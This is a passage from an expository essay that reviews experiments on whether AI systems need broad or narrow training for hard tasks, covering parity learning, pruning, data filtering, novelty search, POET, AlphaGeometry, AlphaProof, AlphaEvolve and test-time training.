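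A harder goal can therefore require broader knowledge by making an agent compare more plans, because the agent has to know about the part of the world each plan uses. How many plans it must compare depends partly on what counts as success. Grimm and colleagues (2021) note that leaving out even one policy could mean missing the only optimal one. But a visitor who just wants to get out can stop at the first route that works. A mathematician looking for any valid proof can also stop at the first one, though finding it may take many attempts.

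How broad the knowledge must be also depends on which plans the task allows. If the visitor to the maze may only walk, even comparing routes thoroughly requires no knowledge of anything outside the maze. If the visitor may also bribe a guard or phone the architect, the guard's honesty and the architect's memory become relevant. A formal proof language excludes such options. But a company developing a drug can hire people or try to persuade a regulator, so it needs to know enough about each option to compare them.

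## Experiments that compare broad and narrow training

An agent's training may have to be broader than anything it does afterwards, as with the locksmith who learned the trade partly through conversation. Experimenters can test this by training some neural networks on one task and others on that task plus more, then comparing how well the two groups learn the shared task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) did this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using an artificial task they fully controlled. They wanted to know when people can build an AI system that is strong at one thing and ignorant of the rest. A coding assistant doesn't need to know Roman history or recipes, and a narrow system might be cheaper and safer.

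### Sixteen bits in four groups

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In a parity task, only some positions count, and the learner has to work out which ones from many example strings and their answers. Suppose positions 1, 3 and 5 count. The string 10110 has two ones in those positions, so the answer is 0, while 10111 has three, so the answer is 1.

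Michaud and colleagues used strings of 64 random bits with four switches in front. Each switch is assigned its own four bits. If only one switch is on, the answer is the parity of its four bits. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 assigned bits, which is also the parity of the four smaller answers. A network that has already computed the smaller answers, say 1, 0, 1 and 1, only has to work out whether they contain an odd number of ones.

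In one experiment, 40 networks were trained on equal numbers of examples from four component tasks and a composite task that combines them. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. These networks had about five times as much practice at the composite task, since it made up a fifth of the examples in the broader training.

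### Why a nearly correct guess is useless

There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a learner gets no sign that it is getting close. If it has found 15 of the 16 positions, its answer is still wrong whenever the missing bit is a one, which happens half the time, so it does no better than guessing. In general, a guessed set of positions has no correlation with the right answer unless it is exactly the right set (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*). Each component task is far easier to learn because there are only 635,376 ways to choose its four positions. Like Solomonoff's training sequences, the components allow each part of the solution to be tested separately.

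Networks learn parities by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error, rather than by guessing whole sets of positions at random. Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of networks could learn parities of two to four bits in strings of up to 30. The error hardly changed for most of the training and then dropped suddenly, but the connections to the right positions had been growing stronger the whole time. For larger parities, this early signal becomes too weak to be useful.

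In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer between the input and the output. A network with k + 1 hidden neurons can represent any parity of k bits exactly, but a standard form of gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with k to make any real progress. The theorem shows that a network can fail to learn something it could easily represent. It doesn't directly explain the failures on 16 bits, because with a million training steps it guarantees nothing for parities of fewer than about 250 bits.

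The 16-bit task is hard for gradient descent, but not for every method. Each example gives a linear equation with 64 unknowns, where an unknown is 1 if its position counts and 0 if it doesn't. About 75 random examples almost always determine the solution. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, can then find it in a fraction of a second without any component tasks. So whether a task requires broader training can depend on how the agent learns. However, Gaussian elimination fails if even a small fraction of the answers are wrong, and researchers believe no fast method exists for that version.

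### Climbing a staircase

Parity is easier to analyse if the bits are +1 and −1, because the parity is then just their product. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the product of ten variables with a "staircase" that adds up all the shorter products on the way to it:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀.

The staircase function is the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀, and the bare product is its last term alone. Both depend on the same ten variables out of 30. The same network with the same settings learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the bare product. On the staircase, the network learned x₁ first, which made x₁x₂ easier to find, and so on up to the full product. The staircase is much easier to learn, even though it looks more complicated, because each step gives feedback on one more variable.

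Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how hard a function is to learn by its "leap", the largest number of new variables a learner must find at once when it learns the terms in the best order. They conjecture that a function with a leap of L and d input variables takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps if L is 1. They prove this for one class of functions and a simplified form of training. With 100 input variables, a product of four variables has a leap of 4 and would take about 100³, or a million, steps. Adding the product of the first two variables to the function lowers the leap to 2 and the number of steps to about 100.

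The same formula roughly explains why networks could not learn the composite task. Learning a four-bit parity in a 64-bit string takes about 64³, or 260,000, steps, whereas learning a 16-bit parity takes about 64¹⁵, or 10²⁷. A network that has already learned the components has no new positions to find for the composite. It only has to combine four values, which is like learning another four-bit parity.

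If this explanation is right, networks with two hidden layers should have an advantage, because they can compute the four small parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. Michaud and colleagues found that these networks learned much faster. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and only 16 of 40 did when that layer was widened to match the total number of connections in the two-layer networks. But the explanation is incomplete, since even networks with one hidden layer benefited from the component tasks, though they had no later layer in which to combine the results.

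A learner may not need separate component tasks either, because the whole curriculum can come from the target task. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that a network can learn some large parities if it begins with strings in which nearly all the bits have the same value. In such strings, changing one relevant bit usually changes the answer in a predictable direction, so the network gets some feedback on each relevant bit separately. They also proved that networks trained on the same mix of examples in no particular order need more training steps. A learner can also be given the answers to the intermediate steps. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that this reduces the training needed for parities from exponential to polynomial in the length of the string.

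### From parities to language models

Developers often train language models in a similar way to the composite task. The model writes a chain of steps, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes every step in a successful chain more likely. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved in a simplified model that training reinforces a step only if a correct final answer is more likely when the model takes that step than when it doesn't. They call the ratio of these two probabilities the task-advantage ratio.

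Suppose a problem takes 16 steps and a model learns only from whether its final answer is right. If every step is right, the answer is right, and otherwise it is right half the time by luck. If the model gets each of the other 15 steps right with probability q, a correct answer is 1 + q¹⁵ times as likely when the remaining step is right as when it is wrong. If q is 0.9, this ratio is about 1.2, and training can make steady progress. If q is 0.1, the ratio is higher than 1 by only 10⁻¹⁵, and the model would need an enormous number of attempts before the difference became noticeable. A model therefore has to be fairly good at the individual steps before it can learn to combine them from final answers alone. This is a plausible reason why general-purpose models are good starting points for hard tasks, though practice at those particular steps would do just as well.

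*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result in language models. Its composite task combines two skills, answering questions from memorised facts and answering them from facts in the prompt. Models that had practised both skills separately nearly doubled their scores after further training on 12,800 composite problems. Models that had practised only one skill did not learn to generalise well. Neither did models that had started with composite problems, even though they scored as high before the further training as the models with both skills. The task is closer to real use than strings of bits, but the extra training that helped was again practice on parts of the target task.

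### Prerequisites and unrelated subjects

All the extra training in Michaud and colleagues' experiment was on parts of the composite task. They didn't test whether training on four-bit parities at other positions, or on other subjects, would have helped. Their result supports the idea that a hard skill may be learnable only by way of easier ones, but it doesn't show that learning a hard skill requires knowledge of unrelated subjects. They also describe the task as fairly contrived and say it is unclear how strong the effect is for real tasks. They point out that in many domains, people train good specialised models on data from that domain alone. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need the broad collection of text that language models learn from.

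Some evidence suggests that unrelated skills don't help each other. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied networks that learn several parity tasks, none of which is part of another. They described the training with equations in which each skill develops independently, at a rate proportional to its share of the examples. A skill that makes up a fifth of the data therefore takes five times as many steps to learn as it would alone. They fitted a single constant using a network trained on one task, and the equations then correctly predicted when a network trained on five tasks would learn each one. Because the equations assume that the skills develop independently, their accuracy suggests that this is roughly true of these networks.

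Broad training can make a model worse at particular tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a robot control model trained on 12 tasks did better on those tasks than one trained on all 100. The developers then assembled models that had each trained on only some of the tasks, and used earlier tests to choose one for each task. This set succeeded in 40.6% of attempts across the 100 tasks, compared with 27.2% for a single model shared across tasks. The developers acknowledge that part of the gain came from choosing good versions of the models and from changes in how they ran them, so it is hard to say how much was due to specialisation.

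### Cutting a skill out of a broad network

Even if a network has to learn many things to master one of them, developers might be able to remove the rest afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this kind of removal on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three components and a composite. They tried to keep one composite and remove the other by pruning (deleting neurons). They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the error on the composite they wanted to keep, and deleted neurons starting with those that changed it least.

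The wanted skill deteriorated quickly as Michaud and colleagues deleted neurons, but 1,000 more training steps on it could repair much of the damage. That is too few steps to learn a composite from scratch, so the remaining neurons must have kept part of the mechanism. The unwanted skill was also hard to remove. Even after deleting as many neurons as they could without ruining the wanted skill, they could often recover part of the unwanted one with a little training. The two skills were almost separate in some networks and thoroughly mixed in others, though the networks differed only in their random starting values.

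Pruning worked better after a different kind of training, in which Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted composite and added a penalty that pushes all the connections of an unhelpful neuron towards zero together. They could then delete more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill regardless of how many neurons they had deleted. Knowledge of an unrelated family of tasks can therefore be removed without harming the wanted skill. The experiment did not test whether the network could perform the wanted composite without its components, which it probably still computes on the way to the answer.

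Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. For recognising only the even digits in handwriting, pruning a network that knew all ten digits produced smaller accurate networks than training on even digits from scratch. Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose language model with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), was also pruned to specialise it in Python code. For a given final size and amount of new Python text, the pruned model predicted code better than a network trained from scratch, and it also beat a network trained to imitate a larger model. This comparison leaves out all the text used to train the original Llama, so it shows only that someone who already has a broad model should start from it.

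Deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well, after further training, as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. The network apparently had no distinct set of neurons for Python. Michaud and colleagues didn't measure what else the pruned model could still do. They suggest that general-purpose models may have learned a large collection of specific skills, in which case people should be able to extract the ones they need. Alternatively, the models' abilities may come from a single general algorithm, which may make it hard to build an equally strong narrow system.

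### Tiny networks for single kinds of puzzle

The Tiny Recursive Model is a good example of how much a network can do with only narrow training. Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced it in the 2025 paper *Less is More*. Each type of puzzle gets its own network, which has never learned from ordinary text. For most puzzles, the network has at most a few million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for a large language model. It holds the puzzle, a current answer and numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process.

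Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 87.4% of 423,000 others. A second version solved 85.3% of large mazes in which the shortest path was more than 110 steps long. The version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. The language models in her comparison, including DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion parameters, scored zero on the puzzles for which she gives their results.

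Narrow training alone was not enough. A network with 27 million parameters, trained on the same 1,000 Sudokus to give the whole answer at once, also scored zero. Repeated revision evidently made much of the difference. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites an analysis of an earlier model of the same kind, which found that its results on another test came mainly from this outer loop of revision. People also supplied some knowledge, all of it about Sudoku, through the training data. They made 1,000 shuffled copies of each puzzle, for example by swapping digits, which required knowing which changes leave a puzzle valid.

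Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people usually find easy. Each shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tiny model scored 44.6% on the first version and 7.8% on the harder second version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model at the time, scored 37.0% and 4.9%, though Grok 4, another general-purpose model, did better than the tiny model on both. The tiny model relied on what *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) describes as heavy data augmentation and combining many attempts. It attempted up to 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle and gave its most common answer.

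General-purpose models have since overtaken the tiny model by a wide margin. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% on the first version of the benchmark in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on the second in February 2026. The tiny model was tested on a different set of puzzles from the same benchmark, but that cannot explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points. Sudoku and mazes are even easier for a general-purpose model that can run code, because it can write a standard search program that solves any such puzzle. Doing so would draw on knowledge of programming, which the tiny model did without.

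The results on ARC-AGI and Sudoku fit the earlier distinction between tasks with varied contents and tasks with predictable ones. Every Sudoku has the same rules, so a small network can learn one procedure and reuse it. Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, and general-purpose models now have a large lead on these puzzles. But those models are also vastly larger, and developers may have trained them on similar puzzles, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from training on other subjects.

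### Olympiad geometry

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It combines a program that deduces facts from a diagram by fixed rules with a language model that suggests what to add to the diagram. For example, the rules alone may not be enough to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has equal angles opposite those sides. If the model suggests marking the midpoint of the third side, the program can split the triangle into two identical halves, which shows that the angles are equal. For harder problems, AlphaGeometry alternates between deducing facts and adding points until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

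AlphaGeometry's language model learned entirely from computer-generated theorems and proofs. DeepMind's researchers generated random diagrams, used a deduction program to find everything that followed, and traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. When a proof used points that the theorem's statement didn't mention, those points became examples of useful additions to a diagram. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, close to the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. The deduction program solved 14 without the language model.

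Later work showed that even the language model was unnecessary. In 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the deduction rules with Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns geometry into algebra, and solved 21 of the 30 problems on an ordinary computer. In 2025 another team solved 28 with HAGeo, a program that chooses extra points using rules of thumb instead of a neural network. They also found that adding points at random was enough to reach the level of a silver medallist, so most of the difficulty lay in trying enough points quickly.

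This is strong evidence that a narrow system can solve problems that almost everyone finds extremely hard. AlphaGeometry contained knowledge of geometry and nothing about the world, and HAGeo contained even less learned knowledge. But people translated the problems into a formal language, and the test left out those that the language could not express. The contest also uses problems that a student can solve in a few hours with known techniques, whereas a research problem may need a new technique.

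### Removing one field from the training text

Experimenters can also start with broad training data and remove one subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of key terms to find documents on the subject. In one version they removed every document with enough of these terms, and in another they had a small language model check some of the documents first. The first, stricter version removed about 8% to 9% of documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text, using as much text in total as they used for an unfiltered model.

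The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous subjects, and did no better than chance when they could not see a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss on tests of other academic subjects, physical common sense and reading comprehension. Training the filtered models on a further 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text did not bring their knowledge up to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them, since they could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

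Other knowledge can still make up for part of what is missing. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a model on chess games but gave it no feedback on moves made in response to check (an attack on the king). The model often ignored the check, giving about half of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of it. But among the legal replies, the one it rated most probable was the player's actual move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a model with full feedback and 30% for chance. The model evidently learned most of what it needed to choose a good reply from the rest of the game.

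When Marosi and Antal restored the missing feedback, the best-prepared chess models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data they would have needed from scratch, or 3% to 7.5% counting some steps that only prepared the training program. As a control, Marosi and Antal taught the same models an arbitrary rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real rule. The models' earlier progress therefore helped specifically with the real rule. Marosi and Antal found a similar effect when they withheld the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model.

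These results are compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' failure to restore the biology. Marosi and Antal cite an earlier study in which a filtered medical skill returned after further training on less than 0.2% of the original amount of text. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, 0.2% would be about 1.1 billion tokens, several times as many as they used in their attempt. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can work in some fields without knowing another, but that it learns the missing field much faster if it knows neighbouring ones. In the chess experiment the neighbouring knowledge was also about chess, so this is another case of breadth within a subject.

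### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A network can do its task well without a coherent picture of even the one domain it was trained on. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns and found valid routes between new pairs of places. Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the networks' directions implied. The map contained many streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

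The errors mattered when the journeys included detours. When Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing 1% of the turns, the success rate of a network trained on the shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. With more detours, the network failed almost every time. Broader training helped, even though it covered only the same Manhattan streets. A network trained on random journeys handled detours far better, because it had practised getting out of places that a sensible route would avoid.

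Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict the orbits of planets had learned Newton's law of gravity. The network predicted the orbits very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on the force on each planet, which should have been enough for it to predict those forces if it had learned Newton's law. Its answers followed no sensible law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Johannes Kepler likewise described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, but a description of orbits is of little use for working out forces.

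Vafa and colleagues also found that networks whose guesses were closer to the true laws learned new tasks in the same domain more easily. An incoherent model can therefore be good enough for a familiar task but make a new one harder to learn. Similarly, MuZero's model was less reliable for unfamiliar policies.

### From puzzles to very hard tasks

The taxi and orbit experiments can show that an agent doesn't need a coherent model to do well on problems like those in its training, which is a reason to be careful about inferring an agent's knowledge from its success. But the networks failed as soon as the task became less familiar, so the experiments can't show that an agent could solve a very hard problem without such a model. They also don't compare knowledge of one subject with knowledge of many.

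AlphaGeometry and the Tiny Recursive Model are counterexamples to the claim that every hard task requires broad knowledge. But like the chess and Go programs, they work on tasks where the rules are exact and practice is easy to generate. When a narrow system fails, that is only weak evidence that the task requires broad knowledge, because a better narrow design might succeed. On Sudoku, for example, a change in design raised the score from zero to 87%.

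The parity experiment is the only one of these in which the advantage of broader training clearly grows with difficulty. Networks can learn a four-bit parity directly, but they couldn't learn the 16-bit one without training on its components. But Michaud and colleagues, like Solomonoff, used a known solution to choose the easier tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the prerequisites of an unsolved problem come from its own field.

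Filtering training data could come closest to answering the question, but O'Brien and colleagues measured its effects mostly with exam questions, which may miss what matters for research. If one hard problem in a thousand depended on a fact from the filtered field, the average score would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

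## Experiments on learning aimed at one hard problem

The component tasks for the 16-bit parity came from a known solution, which an unsolved problem doesn't have. To find easier tasks for such a problem, a program can generate many tasks without making any of them the goal, in the hope that solving some will help with harder ones. Or it can keep one target fixed and learn from its attempts at that target and at similar problems. Researchers have tried both, and the results bear on whether a single hard goal, including an engineering goal, requires open-ended learning.

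### Rewarding a robot for ending up somewhere new

A search can fail because its measure of progress is misleading. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) shows this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using its distance from the walls in six directions and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm tests a population of networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats this for up to 250,000 trials. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out. But the hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal. To reach the goal from one of these, a robot would first have to drive away from it, which would lower its score.

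Novelty search scores a robot by how far its final position is from the nearest places where other robots finished. The program doesn't use distance to the goal to choose which networks to copy, and only checks whether a robot has arrived. Once many robots have finished in the dead ends, another one that finishes there scores almost nothing, so networks whose robots reach new places are copied more.

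In Lehman and Stanley's *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while direct optimisation solved it in 3. Choosing networks at random solved it in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal did not help. In an easier maze, novelty search and direct optimisation always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less its score can guide a search towards it. The 16-bit parity task is an extreme case of this problem.

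The search visited most of the maze, but the successful networks were tiny, averaging about 33 connections, and typically drove directly to the goal. The breadth was in the search, since the population had to try many places before a network could learn a single route.

### Inventing the obstacle courses as well

Novelty search explores one fixed maze, while *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) also generates its own tasks. These are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional simulation. A separate small neural network controls the walker on each course. POET starts with flat ground and a random network, then repeats three steps.

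The algorithm makes new courses by randomly changing old ones whose walkers do well, for instance by widening the gaps. It keeps a new course only if a copy of the old course's walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as success, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. Among these, it gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones. It then trains every walker a little on its own course. It also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses, and if one does better than a course's current walker, a copy of it replaces that walker.

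Wang and colleagues then used the same training method to train new walkers directly on individual courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 for wide gaps, 39.6 for rugged ground and 13.6 for high stumps. The walkers had learned to stand still in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling over.

A gradual curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course, did better. It often worked on the least difficult of three groups of courses but failed on the two harder groups. When Wang and colleagues switched off the exchange of walkers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

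One of these exchanges shows why training only on the target task can fail. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 after further training. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

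These comparisons favor POET in two ways. First, the gradual curriculum got as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses that led to the target, but POET was also training walkers on up to 19 other courses at the same time. POET could not have identified the useless courses in advance, so someone with a single target would have to train on all of them. Second, Wang and colleagues chose their targets from the courses POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. Ten days of training on 256 processor cores might instead produce an excellent walker for a different course.

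### Small worlds with stepping stones in them

Critics can also object that the experimenters built worlds in which stepping stones were bound to exist. In the curriculum test, five numbers describe the obstacles on a course: the ground's roughness and the minimum and maximum gap width and stump height. A small change to any of these numbers makes the course slightly easier or harder. The maze was small, and its outer walls limited where a robot could finish.

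When Lehman and Stanley removed two of those walls, so that robots could drive off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could always finish somewhere new by driving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes.

"Abandoning Objectives" reports that direct optimisation did no better than novelty search, with 2 successes in 100 runs. A large number of possible behaviours also does not by itself make novelty search fail. It still solved the original hard maze consistently when each robot was described by 200 positions along its route instead of only the last one. POET was given no information about which courses would lead to which.

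The reply shows that direct optimisation doesn't solve the problem either, but it doesn't show that novelty search would work in an open world, where distinguishing a promising novelty from a pointless one takes knowledge. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), POET's developers accept that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Even in the successful runs, every stepping stone was another maze position or another obstacle course. The experiments support breadth within a domain, much as the parity experiments did, but they provide little evidence about breadth across domains.

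### Variants of a single theorem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in the formal proof language Lean, can work toward a fixed target theorem by learning from variants of it. A neural network suggests possible next steps and a search procedure explores them, as in AlphaZero. If this fails on a hard theorem, AlphaProof can use "test-time reinforcement learning", in which it keeps learning while it works on the problem. A language model writes many variants of the theorem. AlphaProof attempts both the variants and the original, trains its network on what it finds, and tries again with the improved network.

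Rute (2024), writing on a forum for Lean users, relays examples of variants from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might first try to prove the statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Solomonoff's trainer had to know the solution, but nobody needs to know it to write variants like these. However, a variant may be easy for reasons unrelated to the original problem, and then proving it teaches the network little that helps with the original.

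The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives the results by subject. On past Olympiad problems in algebra, the system solved 44.8% with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips, 53.1% with 12 hours, and 72.6% by learning from variants, with 500 chip-days per problem. In number theory the three figures were 38.6%, 61.3% and 75.7%. Combinatorics was much harder for the system, at 11.2%, 13.5% and 20.3%.

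The learning runs used 1,000 times as much computing power as the 12-hour searches, so these figures don't separate the gain from learning from the gain from trying longer. Some of the gain in algebra may have come from learning, since 360 times more searching added about 8 percentage points, while the next thousandfold increase, with learning, added about 19. In number theory, however, the extra searching added more than the learning did. On geometry problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, the system did slightly worse with learning (35.0%) than with 12 hours of search alone (39.5%).

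AlphaProof was trained on a great deal of mathematics before it attempted any particular theorem. Its 3-billion-parameter network was trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of proof steps from Lean's mathematical library, and then on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaProof also had help there from a general-purpose model on problems that require finding an answer before proving it. According to a passage of the paper that a reader quotes in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread begun by Wieser (2025), a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one for every such problem. Gemini had broad training, but it may have used only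 the mathematical part of that training to guess the answers.

### Learning outside the network

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, stores what it learns in a database of programs and leaves its language models unchanged. A user supplies a working program, which may be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from the database and puts it in a prompt with a few others for inspiration. Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve runs the scoring function on the new program and stores it in the database with its score.

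AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks gives 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, works for complex numbers, and extends to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a standard search program. After 15 changes, the program added random noise to help it explore and favoured whole and half numbers, among other things.

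AlphaEvolve, which is built on general-purpose models, improved the matrix multiplication record for 14 sizes of matrix. It did better than DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor, a system specialised for that problem. The two systems also searched in very different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broad training.

Another result came from scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. A machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while its processors are still half free. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula that ranks machines for each new job, and tested candidates in a simulator based on records of past workloads. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The winning score was

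−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal, and to more if they aren't. If a job would use half of each resource on one machine, the score is −3. If it would use 80% of the processors and 20% of the memory on another, the score is −5.25, so the scheduler prefers the first machine. The formula recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. It uses only two quantities, but finding it took a simulator, built by people, that contained a great deal of information about Google's machines and workloads.

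AlphaEvolve also worked on chips and on kernels, small programs that carry out one heavy computation on a chip. It found a better rule for dividing up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. It also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, although software used later in the design process would have caught these anyway.

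Novikov and colleagues removed components of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. It did worse on both when they removed either the database of earlier programs or the background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, it also did worse with only a small language model. But small models are weaker in general, so this result doesn't show whether the larger ones helped through broader knowledge or better programming.

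Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, doesn't isolate the effect of broad training either. FunSearch used small models trained only on code, and it needed millions of samples where AlphaEvolve needs thousands. In Levin's search, a thousandfold reduction in samples corresponds to starting with about ten more bits of information about the solution. Broad training may have supplied some of those bits, but the designers also changed much else, including how much information the prompts contained.

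People supplied another part of the knowledge. Two mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve made progress on and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with the system, describes months of effort to find constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that needs manual experiments. AlphaEvolve therefore starts after someone has turned the problem into a bounded task.

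### Training the model on one problem

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, went further than AlphaEvolve by changing the language model itself. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released for anyone to use. In each round, the model writes 512 attempts at the problem, mostly starting from promising earlier solutions. A program scores them, and training makes the best attempts more probable. After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, the user keeps the best solution. A run costs about $500.

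Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to raise the average score, which encourages safe attempts. TTT-Discover needs only one excellent attempt, so it weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's score. If β is 10, an attempt that scores 1.2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scores 1.0. The method adjusts β during training because a large value makes training unstable early on, and a small one gives late improvements too little extra weight to learn from.

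One of TTT-Discover's targets was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that, when each number in the second group is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences. As n grows, the smallest possible count of the most common difference, divided by n, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. The best upper bound found by people was 0.380927, which AlphaEvolve lowered to 0.380924 and TTT-Discover to 0.380876.

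The same model without further training reached 0.380906 in 25,600 independent attempts. That beat AlphaEvolve and accounts for about three eighths of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve. A good part of that improvement therefore came from the model's initial knowledge combined with many attempts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran the method on Qwen3-8B, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the large model. On Erdős's problem, the small model with training scored 0.380932, which was worse than the large model without training. The small model with training did better than the large one without it on two other problems, which ask how flat or peaked the overlap between a function and its shifted mirror image can be. Training on the problem itself can sometimes make up for a weaker starting model.

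Unlike TTT-Discover, independent attempts neither train the model nor build on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, builds on earlier solutions without training. With the same model and number of attempts, it closed about 40% of the gap between the independent attempts and TTT-Discover on the first of the two overlap problems. On Erdős's problem it did worse than the independent attempts. But its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer, so its results probably understate what can be done without training.

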